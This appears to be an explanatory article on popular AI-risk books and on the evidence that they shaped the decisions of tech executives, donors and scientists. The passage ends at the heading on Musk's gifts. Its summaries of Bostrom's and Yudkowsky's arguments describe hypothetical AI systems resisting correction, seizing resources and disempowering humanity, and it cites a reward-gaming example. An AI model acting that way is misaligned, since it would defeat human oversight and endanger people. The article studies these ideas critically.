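# Popular books on AI risk and their influence on executives, donors and officials

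## The books, their arguments and what counts as influence

Several books for general readers discuss the danger that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might escape human control. Four of the best known are *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Human Compatible* (2019) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, *The Alignment Problem* (2020) by the writer Brian Christian, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Others include James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017). Executives, donors and former officials have praised several of these books. It is harder to establish whether the books changed what these people did, and the answer depends partly on what each author asked readers to believe.

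A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The authors all worry that a very capable but poorly aligned system could create an existential risk. They disagree widely about how likely that is and what to do about it.

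### *Superintelligence* (2014)

Bostrom, then director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had no particular audience in mind. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, that he tried to write what an earlier version of himself would have found useful. He wanted more people to take seriously the idea that success in AI research could bring an existential risk, and to break that worry into problems that researchers could work on.

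Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) starts from a point the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all such tasks could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review in the journal *Futures*, explains how Bostrom models the speed of this process. A system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it further ("recalcitrance"). At some point the system may contribute more to its own improvement than its developers do. Effort then rises with the system's ability, and growth could become very fast. One project might get far enough ahead of its rivals to achieve its goals on a global scale.

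In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) had already made two claims about what those goals would be. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, which is equally useful for any goal. A highly intelligent machine could have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will still share many intermediate goals. Staying in existence, acquiring resources and preventing anyone from changing its final goal helps an agent achieve almost any goal.

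Together, the two claims imply that a superintelligence with a carelessly chosen goal would have reason to resist correction and to take resources that people need, even without malice. Its designers would have little chance of fixing the mistake afterwards, so Bostrom concludes that they must solve the problem of control before they build the system. "We may only ever get one shot at this," he remarked in an article on the website of the Oxford Martin School, to which his centre belonged.

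Early critics doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion. Brundage cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that intelligence is a collection of many separate skills, so no single project could find one improvement that would put it far ahead of the rest of the world. He also cites Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, who suggested in 2015 that growing complexity might keep machines from improving further. Bengio has since become one of the most prominent people warning of existential risk.

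The more damaging objection concerns power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help an agent reach many goals but denies that a catastrophe follows. Money would help Thorstad reach many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. For Bostrom's conclusion to hold, artificial agents would have to value power so much, and everything else so little, that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it. Thorstad examines a leading informal argument and a leading mathematical one and finds that neither establishes this. The danger could still be real, since he shows only that these arguments fail to support the conclusion. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the same distinction about earlier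 sceptics, who showed that a satisfactory general proof was missing but left the claim itself open.

Bostrom's own writing contains a partial reply. An agent with one overwhelming final goal would have no scruples to weigh against power, and the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) observes that Bostrom appeals to the possibility of such goals when he answers critics. That possibility is enough for the orthogonality thesis, but a forecast of catastrophe also requires such goals to be likely, which is the claim Thorstad challenges. Bostrom's practical advice has also clearly changed since 2014, when he favored precaution. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) presents his recent working paper on the timing of superintelligence as a case for cautious acceleration.

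### *Human Compatible* (2019)

Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, argues that the flaw lies in how researchers define success. In what he calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective and judge it by how well it achieves that objective. But nobody can write down everything that people care about, and a capable machine will sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out. In one of Russell's illustrations, a superintelligent system given the task of curing cancer as fast as possible induces tumours in every living person, because mass human trials are the quickest way to find a cure.

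His remedy is to remove the certainty. Russell offers three principles, which he intends as guidance for developers and not as lines of code:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

A machine that might be wrong about its goal has a reason to ask before it acts and to accept correction, since a person's objection is evidence about the goal. One possible technical basis is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from their behaviour.

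Language models have made it less plausible that a machine would take its instructions completely literally. Bostrom wrote three years before researchers published the design behind today's language models, as Quillette (2024) points out, and Russell wrote three years before ChatGPT. Thorstad tried the cancer case on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was by then far from the best available, asking whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons. Thorstad concludes that nobody should assume, without argument, that future systems will need to be given goals in such a crude form. The test is weak evidence, because a decent answer in a chat reveals little about how a far stronger agent would act with real resources. Bostrom's remarks to Fitch suggest that the disagreement is over the difference between understanding what people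 feel and caring about it. He notes that psychopaths often understand without caring.

Reviewers had raised a version of this objection when *Human Compatible* came out. David Leslie in *Nature* and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in *The New York Times* both doubted that a machine could be truly intelligent but lack common-sense values. In the book, Russell had already replied to several common arguments for dismissing the risk. He attributes much of their persistence to tribalism among AI researchers, who may see the warning as an attack on their field. That may explain some of the hostility, but it does not answer the question about common sense.

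### *The Alignment Problem* (2020)

Christian came to the subject as a reporter. *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning* (Polhemus, 2020) reports that his book draws on four years of research. *The Alignment Problem* (Christian, 2020) begins much closer to the present, with résumé-filtering software that turns out, years later, to have a gender bias, and bail and parole algorithms that appear to assess Black and White defendants differently. The software learned these patterns from data, without anyone choosing them. Christian then follows the researchers who are trying to make learning systems do what people intend.

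In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, Wiblin and Harris (2021) interview Christian about many of the methods in his book. These include shaping, in which a trainer rewards steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself, imitation, which means learning from human example, and inference, which means working out what people want from what they do. Russell's idea of uncertainty also comes up. *Brian Christian Publishes The Alignment Problem* (2020), from Russell's Berkeley research centre, CHAI, lists more than a dozen of the centre's researchers, including Russell, whose work features in the book. Christian's readers therefore learn about a good part of Russell's programme through journalism about people at work.

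The main objection to reading Christian's book as a warning about extinction is that present-day failures are weak evidence for a future catastrophe. Thorstad does not discuss Christian, but his treatment of similar cases applies. In one, an agent rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head. The example proves that trainers can reward the wrong thing, but not that a far more capable system would have goals so distorted that it would disempower humanity to reach them. Christian is less exposed to this objection than the other authors because he describes the risks only as ethical and potentially existential, and a biased bail algorithm is a problem whatever happens with superintelligence.

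### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025)

Yudkowsky has been making his case for almost two decades. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. Their book, written for a broad audience, came out in September 2025. A long online supplement contains further replies to critics.

Kraus (2025) sets out the reasoning in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the site Lawfare. AI companies want to build superintelligence, and no law of physics forbids it, so somebody will eventually succeed. Engineers arrange billions of numbers and let an optimisation procedure adjust them over trillions of words of text, rather than writing the system line by line, and nobody can work out from the resulting numbers what the system will do. Yudkowsky and Soares sum this up by calling AI systems "grown, not crafted". Training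 a system to succeed also trains it to behave as if it wanted things, in the mundane sense that a chess program behaves as if it wanted to win.

The book argues that an AI may develop wants its trainers did not intend. Evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, yet humans crave ice cream and Doritos. Similarly, a system trained to be helpful could acquire strange goals that have nothing to do with people. Humanity would lose a conflict with such a system, as a cavalry regiment from 1825 would lose to a modern army. The book therefore calls for an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence.

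Most of this depends on a sharp break between systems that engineers can safely study and the first system able to kill everyone. Kraus argues that if progress is gradual, engineers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their supplement that an AI people can test without dying operates under different conditions from one that could kill them all, much as a spacecraft that passes every test on Earth may still fail near Mars. They add that any AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus answers that they never make clear why they expect such a sharp break. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, also criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for barely defending their assumption that nobody can soon build a system that answers questions superbly but has no long-term goals of its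 own. The reviewer still thinks no company should be trying to build superintelligence.

### Routes and evidence

A book's influence is easier to recognise when its authors ask for something specific. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt to AI development, so a legislator who reads them and then proposes a treaty on AI chips is doing roughly what they asked. Bostrom's effect on policy is harder to trace. Brundage admired his book but complained that its chapters on society offer few concrete suggestions, and almost any grant for safety research would be consistent with those chapters.

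A book can influence decision-makers directly, when they read it and act differently because of it, or indirectly, by changing public debate, press coverage or vocabulary in ways that affect them even if they have never opened it. Indirect influence is especially hard to trace through vocabulary. An official who speaks of "the alignment problem" may seem to be echoing Christian, but Christian took the phrase from researchers, and the official may have too. Bostrom told Fitch that he had succeeded in his first aim, winning attention, and that some funders and other influential people in the AI world now took the problem seriously. His statement does not distinguish those who read *Superintelligence* from those who picked up its ideas secondhand.

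For the direct route, evidence comes in grades, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the book | The person could have read it | Someone sent a copy, and it sits unread |
| Endorsing it in public | The person is willing to recommend it | The person agreed beforehand, or knows the author |
| Saying it changed one's mind | The person remembers a change and credits the book | People often misremember why they changed |
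| Citing it in a decision | The person found it useful for justifying the decision | The person added the citation after choosing |
| Records from before the decision that show the change | The person had one plan before reading and another after | Some other event in the same period |

Endorsements are by far the easiest evidence of influence to collect. Christian's own web page for the book carries praise from Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, and Jennifer Pahlka, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, but neither mentions a change of mind. Even a close reading may not change a reader's mind. Before reading Yudkowsky and Soares, The Argument's reviewer was uncertain whether anyone could safely shape an AI's wants, and was still uncertain afterwards.

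Records from before a decision are very useful because they show the starting point without relying on anyone's memory. For example, a dated email or draft budget might omit AI safety, while the final budget includes it. Private donors and companies have no duty to publish such records.

### Counterfactual influence and selection

Counterfactual influence is the difference between what a person did and what they would have done without the book. For a decision that can go either way, it is a subtraction:

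influence = (chance that the person acts, having read the book) − (chance that the same person acts, not having read it)

Suppose a donor is 60% likely to give $10 million to AI safety research, and reading the book raises the chance to 75%. The book's influence is 15 percentage points, so its expected effect is $1.5 million of extra giving, not $10 million. If the donor does give, and the book could not have discouraged the gift, the chance that the gift depended on the book is 15 ÷ 75, or 20%. In the other 80% of cases, the donor would have given anyway but might still sincerely thank the author.

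This estimate depends on the donor's 60% starting chance of giving, which nobody can observe. If that chance had been 20%, the book's influence would have been 55 percentage points. Disputes about whether a book influenced someone are therefore usually about what that person would have done without it. Measuring only whether someone gave can also miss real effects, because a book may lead a donor to give two years earlier, give more or choose a different laboratory.

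Selection makes the starting point even harder to judge, because people already worried about a subject are more likely to read, praise and cite books about it. If 75 of 100 readers like the invented donor give, and 10 of 100 wealthy people who have no interest in AI and never read the book give, simply comparing the groups would suggest that the book raised giving by 65 points. But 60 of the readers would have given without the book, so it accounts for 15 points, and the other 50 are a difference that existed before anyone read it.

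Some of the books' readers were already involved in the subject. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who praised *The Alignment Problem*, had helped to found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, years before Christian published the book. Russell, whose own work appears in the book, also praised it. The Argument's reviewer had been debating Yudkowsky for years.

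Influence on readers who are already convinced can still be valuable. A funder who has worried about AI for a decade may not know what to pay for, and Bostrom's second aim was to supply research problems that such a person could support. In that case the book would change where the money went without changing the funder's beliefs.

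## What executives and leading scientists say they read

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, is the most famous reader of any of these books. On 3 August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that *Superintelligence* was "worth reading" and that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes". Sixteen months later he helped to found OpenAI, which went on to make ChatGPT. His actions before the tweet and his later correspondence with his co-founders suggest that the book played a much smaller role in OpenAI's founding than readers might infer from the timing.

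### Musk before the tweet

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, warned Musk about the danger of AI, according to an account by Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson that TIME published. Musk thought in silence for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind to watch what it did. He then kept raising the danger with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, in late-night conversations. Isaacson writes that the two had a heated argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Shortly afterwards, according to Fortune's 2023 summary of the biography, Musk urged Hassabis not to sell DeepMind to Google because he did not want Page to control the future of AI, but Google bought it in 2014.

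Musk also held shares in Vicarious, a San Francisco startup trying to match human vision, language and movement. In June 2014, about two months before the tweet, he discussed both investments on CNBC. He said he was not after a financial return but liked to "keep an eye" on AI because he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome" there. IBTimes' *Elon Musk: Artificial Intelligence 'Potentially More Dangerous Than Nukes'* adds that he brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which an AI controls nuclear weapons and tries to wipe out humanity. When the interviewer half-joked that people could escape to Mars, Musk answered that the AI would chase them there. Besides Bostrom's book, he had also endorsed Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, according to Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*.

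Entrepreneur's *Artificial Intelligence Has Elon Musk Deeply Concerned* concluded that Bostrom's book clearly "had a deep impact" on him. Its evidence was a second tweet, in which Musk hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. This is weak evidence of the book's influence, because Musk had already compared AI to *The Terminator* on television in June, before the August tweet.

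The tweet is therefore an endorsement, which is slightly stronger evidence of influence than owning the book. Musk did not write that the book had changed his mind, and he was almost certainly worried already, so it probably explains little of his concern. It may have sharpened his fears or given him better words for them. Bostrom had been publishing on the subject for years, so some of his ideas may also have reached Musk earlier through other people.

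The publicity is much easier to document. News sites picked up the tweet, and Pasick used it to explain at length why an AI with an innocent goal might destroy people in pursuing it, quoting Bostrom, Barrat and Yudkowsky. Readers who had never heard of Bostrom came across his argument because Musk had mentioned him. This is the diffuse route, and here Musk was the source of the influence.

### How OpenAI began

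Musk later sued OpenAI, and the case made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles these and others that OpenAI released in 2024. Sam Altman, the other main figure in the story, was then running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in startups.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2015 | Altman publishes two blog posts on the danger of superhuman AI and recommends *Superintelligence* |
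| 25 May 2015 | Altman asks Musk whether humanity can be stopped from developing AI, answers "almost definitely not", and suggests that someone other than Google should do it first |
| 24 June 2015 | Altman sends a plan for a lab of seven to ten people, with safety as a "first-class requirement"; Musk replies "Agree on all" |
| July 2015 | Page calls Musk a "speciesist" at a birthday party, on one dating of their quarrel |
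| 20 November 2015 | Altman proposes bylaws under which the board must consent to the release of any technology that might endanger humanity |
| 22 November 2015 | Musk tells the founders to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, and offers to cover whatever others do not |
| 11 December 2015 | The founders announce OpenAI |

In these messages the founders worry about Google and DeepMind and never mention Bostrom. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be terrible news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later a journalist asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who had called his fears hysterical. Musk answered that it was wise to approach AI with caution and to keep any one company or person from controlling it. "That is why we created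 OpenAI," he added.

He wrote this four months after the launch, long before any lawsuit, which makes it the best statement of his motive. It combines fear of AI, to which Bostrom might have contributed, with fear of monopoly. The lack of any reference to the book is weaker evidence against its influence than it seems, because lawyers chose many of the emails for a dispute about OpenAI's corporate form, and the founders also talked in person and by phone.

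### Musk's testimony in 2026

The lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the nonprofit's mission. According to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page replied this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk said that when he called this insane, Page called him a speciesist, meaning someone who favours his own species over other minds. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'," Musk testified. He said he then considered what the opposite of Google would be and settled on an open-source nonprofit.

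Sources disagree on the date of the insult. Isaacson dates the two men's quarrel to 2013. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise et al., 2023), in The New York Times, places the remark at a party for Musk's 44th birthday in July 2015, and IBTimes' *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* follows that account. Musk also testified that the conversation took place in 2015, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026).

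If Isaacson is right, Musk was already arguing passionately about human extinction a year before *Superintelligence* came out. If the later date is right, Altman had proposed the lab in May and Musk had accepted the plan in June, before Page's remark about speciesism at the party. That insult in July could not have prompted the proposal, though it could have strengthened Musk's commitment, and the billion-dollar offer did come afterwards. On either date, Musk's single-cause story does not work as he told it, and neither version gives the book a large role.

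Other parts of the testimony are also hard to reconcile with the emails. Musk told the court that he "came up with the idea" for OpenAI, yet in the earliest of the released messages Altman suggests the project and Musk replies that it is "probably worth a conversation". Musk also testified that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit company and specifically chose not to. In November 2015 he had written to Altman that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders). PBS reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, questioned him about his emails on this subject.

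After eleven years, faulty memory alone could explain these mismatches, but Musk also had a legal interest in the story. His case was stronger if OpenAI had begun as a charity set up against a careless, profit-seeking Google, which the quarrel with Page supported and a philosophy book did not. His failure to credit Bostrom in the remarks that reporters singled out is therefore weak evidence that the book was unimportant to him. Praise for it in the same setting would also have been weak evidence that it mattered.

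Musk also testified that he met Barack Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, a claim that is similarly hard to verify. If he did, a reader of *Superintelligence* took its central worry to a sitting president within about a year of its publication. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that Savitt asked in response whether anyone besides Musk had ever described the meeting that way. A briefing note or an Obama aide's recollection could settle the matter. Until one appears, the claim rests on the word of Musk, who was presenting himself to a jury as a guardian of AI safety. Savitt implied that Musk's concern for safety sharpened whenever someone else was in control.

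Vanity would have the same effect even without a lawsuit, because it is flattering to have seen the danger early and warned the powerful. Altman had similar reasons to look responsible. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) observed that the testimony showed how hard it was for any AI leader to claim the moral high ground.

The court did not resolve these competing histories. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the parties to leave the dangers of AI to humanity out of the trial (Fortune, 2026). She also remarked that the case came down to whom the jurors would believe (Bloomberg Government, *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility*, 2026). On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict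 (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

### Altman and the case for building it first

Altman's praise for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is better evidence of the book's influence than Musk's, because Altman published an argument along with it. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, from February 2015, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that the machine need not be evil. It might be indifferent to people and wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, since most goals could make use of resources that humans need. He added that goals such as self-preservation "could clearly benefit from no humans". This argument is close to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis in everyday language. In the same passage, Altman recommends the book as "the best thing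 I've seen on this topic".

He had evidently absorbed the book's reasoning, which is somewhat stronger evidence of influence than a bare endorsement. But he did not write that it had changed his mind, and he had other sources. He recalled from his student days in Stanford's AI lab that programs often reached their goals in ways nobody had predicted. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute. He might well have reached the same view without Bostrom.

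In the second post, Altman proposed that governments monitor companies working on superhuman AI, require safeguards such as developing it only on computers cut off from any network, and fund safety research. He thought the United States would need a new agency. Three months later he emailed Musk to ask about a "Manhattan Project for AI", and in the same email promised to support regulation aggressively. But in June he advised holding back a planned public letter on regulation until the lab was running, partly because he expected more people to support it then.

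If Bostrom did influence Altman, he may have influenced him towards building what the book warns about. This is plausible because a reader who accepts Bostrom's point that one project could pull decisively ahead, believes that nobody can stop the technology, and distrusts whoever is in front has a reason to enter the race. Altman held all three beliefs. In his second post he wrote that what happens with the first superhuman machine seemed very important, and in his May email he went from the impossibility of stopping AI to the need to beat Google.

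OpenAI's founders, however, chose a strategy that Bostrom's argument counts against. *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015), an AI researcher's long review of the book, interpreted Bostrom as wanting heavy regulation of advanced AI, and perhaps wanting to restrict it to a small set of government-approved researchers. The founders announced nearly the opposite. In his draft of the launch statement, Musk promised to spread AI technology "as broadly as possible", and *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines* (Lashinsky, 2015) described a plan to fund non-commercial research that others could share. Elektor's *OpenAI: Taming Superintelligence by Sharing It* contrasted a single superintelligence, which would give its owner enormous power, with one distributed among everybody, which would benefit everybody.

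Brockman offered a reason for this in March 2016, in answers he drafted for a Wired fact checker. If many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. That works only if no system pulls far ahead of the others, and Bostrom worried that one would.

On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the released emails, wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not automatically solve the safety problem and might increase the danger, and pointed him to an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Musk forwarded the message to his OpenAI co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading researcher, summarised the concern as being that in a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump in ability, openness would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe AI. He conceded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI,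 but said that sharing everything until then was useful for recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

So the founders did consider an argument like Bostrom's, which reached them through a blog three weeks after the launch. They answered it by treating openness as temporary, a point they had not made prominent in public. Bostrom addressed the question himself in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in 2017. He expected openness to do mostly good in the near term and favoured it for safety techniques. But he warned that sharing source code and scientific results when advanced AI was close could tighten the race until no leading project could slow down for safety without falling behind. The paper came too late to affect OpenAI's founding, but it confirms that the founders had not taken their design from him.

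OpenAI's public vocabulary is weak evidence of whether these books influenced its leaders. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge found that the company's official blog had used the word "superintelligence" only twice in about eight years, both times in 2023. But before OpenAI's launch, Brockman told Musk that the announcement mainly had to appeal to AI researchers, many of whom thought such talk was silly.

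The charge that the book helped to start OpenAI is therefore only partly true. Bostrom probably contributed to Altman's sense of how much was at stake, and without that sense Altman would have had less reason to ask whether anyone could stop AI. The worry became a company because Google owned DeepMind and because Musk had money and already feared Page. Even without the book, Altman would have had a rival in Google and an alarmed partner in Musk. In a later email reproduced by The Tech Emails, an archive of trial exhibits, Musk's colleagues told him they shared his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

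### Gates and Nadella

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, spoke publicly about AI both before and after the book appeared, so his views can be compared. Emerj's *All Bill Gates' Artificial Intelligence Quotes* records that in May 2013 a television audience member asked him whether AI would ever surpass the human mind. Gates called it a "solvable problem" and ranked it behind climate change. He expected it to take at least five times as long as the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted. Kurzweil's best-known forecast for human-level AI is 2029, so Gates's estimate, taken literally, was the 2090s or later.

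By January 2015 Gates had changed his view. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit he made one short remark siding with Musk on the danger of superintelligent machines, and newspapers repeated it widely. On 29 March he appeared with Musk and Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, at the Boao Forum, a conference in China. According to Bostrom's own Future of Humanity Institute, he said there that he would "highly recommend" *Superintelligence*. Tegmark (2015), who organised a new programme of AI safety research, reported in *Gates & Musk discuss AI* that Gates also called the programme "absolutely fantastic".

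Gates's reasoning at Boao resembled that of Bostrom's book, which also compares brains with digital hardware. He argued that evolution gave humans a general-purpose learning algorithm, but that it runs on a very slow computer with little memory and can pass on information only through "this funny mouth thing". Once engineers put such an algorithm in silicon, he said, it would be superhuman almost immediately. He asked of people who saw no problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?"

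Between 2013 and 2015, Gates changed his view of how bad the problem could be. He could believe without contradiction that human-level AI was many decades away and that it would overtake people quickly once it arrived. Over the same period, Musk issued warnings, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that AI might end humanity, and Google bought DeepMind. Gates's remark on Reddit also came two months before the earliest of his public recommendations of the book that Emerj collected.

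Gates did not grow steadily more worried afterwards. In January 2016 he thought the possibility of AI with goals unlike ours deserved attention but was not pressing. That June he again recommended *Superintelligence* at the Code Conference, a meeting of technology executives. Quartz's *Bill Gates says these are the two books we should all read* reports that he paired it with Pedro Domingos's *The Master Algorithm*, an enthusiastic book about machine learning, and called AI "the holy grail". In 2018 he described AI as "simply better software".

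Bill Gates made his clearest statement about *Superintelligence* in his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI Has Begun*. He wrote that it, Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Jeff Hawkins's *A Thousand Brains* had "shaped my own thinking on this subject". This reaches the third rung, where a reader credits a book with changing how he thinks. He added that he did not agree with everything in the books and that their authors disagreed with one another. He also thought that the AI advances of the preceding months had not made the problem of control more urgent. That July he described AI's future as neither as grim as some people thought nor as rosy as others did (Henshall 2023, *What Bill Gates Thinks About the Risks From AI*).

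Gates is more believable because he mentioned his disagreements with *Superintelligence* and listed it alongside books that contradict it, which someone merely being polite to its author would not do. But even if the book shaped his thinking, he did not tie it to a decision in any of these statements. BroBible's *Bill Gates Identifies The 'Three Main Risks'* reports that he later chose Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* as his favourite book on AI. His August 2026 memo was much darker than his writing in 2023. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) reports that he warned of lost jobs, new cyber and biological dangers, and systems that people may struggle to control. By then he had watched three more years of AI progress, which is enough to explain the change without any book.

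Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, is a clearer case of endorsement alone. His praise for *The Alignment Problem*, which Christian's publicity repeats, comes from a list of five books that inspired him in 2021. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Brian Christian* (2021) quotes him calling the book "clear and compelling" and saying he liked that it moved "from the theoretical to the practical". He took from it the question of how to teach machines and what to teach them, which fairly summarizes much of Christian's reporting but leaves out the possibility of catastrophe. Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella offers reading list for tech and leadership knowledge* (2021) shows that the list also included a biography of Kierkegaard.

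Nadella recommends many books, so each recommendation reveals less than it would from someone who rarely makes them. He once discussed five in a half-hour interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to Quartz. Christian's book also had no visible effect on Nadella's actions. Microsoft was already offering OpenAI cheap computing power in September 2016, four years before the book came out, and it was preparing to invest $10 billion in the company in late 2022. Supporting OpenAI does not contradict Christian, who did not ask anyone to stop building AI, but Microsoft would probably have done so even if Nadella had never read the book.

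Private notes can be better evidence of reading than public praise. The British technology investor Hogarth, who had no author to please and nothing to promote, writes in *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom* that he finished the book on a flight to the United States and jotted down points that friends might like. One was that AI experts in a set of surveys gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. In 2023 the British government made Hogarth chair of its Frontier AI Taskforce, set up to study the risks of the most advanced systems. The notes show that he read Bostrom with some care, but they do not connect the reading to his appointment or to his work as chair.

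### Bengio and *Human Compatible*

Russell wrote *Human Compatible* for the general public, but he hopes in the preface that it will also help to convince AI specialists to "rethink their fundamental assumptions". At least two eminent specialists responded. One of them, Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on reasoning under uncertainty, wrote in a blurb that the book "made me a convert" to Russell's concerns about controlling superintelligent machines. Book blurbs claim a change of mind much more rarely than they offer praise. However, this is a single sentence that the publisher chose in order to sell copies, and Pearl does not explain in it what he had thought before.

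Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, has given a much fuller account. He was still a sceptic in 2015. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, an interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely from late 2023, he describes the stages in which his view changed.

Bengio had first encountered the idea of existential risk from AI about ten years earlier, when one of his students, David Krueger, was very worried about it. Bengio did not pay much attention, because he thought the danger was far off and the benefits would come first. He also assumed that engineers would build machines to do what people wanted. When he read *Human Compatible* in 2019, "it started to dawn on me" that the problem was not so easy, but he did not sound the alarm. He changed his mind about the danger in the winter of 2023, when GPT,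 the family of language models behind ChatGPT, led him to cut his estimate of when very capable AI might arrive from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20. His reasoning, he told Lovely, was that nobody knew how to make such AI safe and it might come within five years.

In May 2023 Bengio and Hinton were the lead signatories of a statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. That November Bengio took on an international report on the science of AI safety. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, written in July 2024, he describes its panel of 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, with more than 70 experts contributing.

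Of all these readers' accounts, Bengio's is the best evidence that a book influenced its reader directly. He praised *Human Compatible* on its cover, which shows that he knew the book at the time, so his claim to have read it does not depend on memory. He says what the book changed and what it did not. He also admits that he ignored a student who was right to worry and avoided a subject that made him uncomfortable. These admissions are unflattering, so vanity is unlikely to have shaped his account. But he described the book's effect four years after reading it, when he was already campaigning, and people who have changed their minds tend to find early signs of the change when they look back.

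Even if Bengio's memory is accurate, the result cannot be divided into a share due to the book and a share due to GPT. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scientist in his position had a 1% chance of speaking out with neither the book nor GPT, 3% with the book alone, 30% with GPT alone and 60% with both. The book would have raised the chance by 2 percentage points in 2019 and by 30 in 2023, without the scientist rereading it. A book that seems to have had no effect may have prepared someone to react to later events, and anyone who measured its influence soon after publication would miss this.

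Nobody can observe those chances for Bengio, but his fellow prizewinners, Hinton and LeCun, offer a rough comparison. All three saw the same language models. Hinton began warning of extinction in the same month as Bengio, while LeCun kept disagreeing with Bengio in debates. So GPT alone did not settle the question for people who understood it equally well. Three cases are too few to show whether Russell's book made the difference for Bengio or whether he would have come to Hinton's view without it.

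## Gifts that followed the books

A gift is better evidence of conviction than praise because it costs the donor something and usually leaves a record of the amount and date, though seldom of the reason. Several large gifts to AI safety came within months of one of these books, so the timing needs checking against other events in the donor's life.

### Musk's $10 million and $38 million

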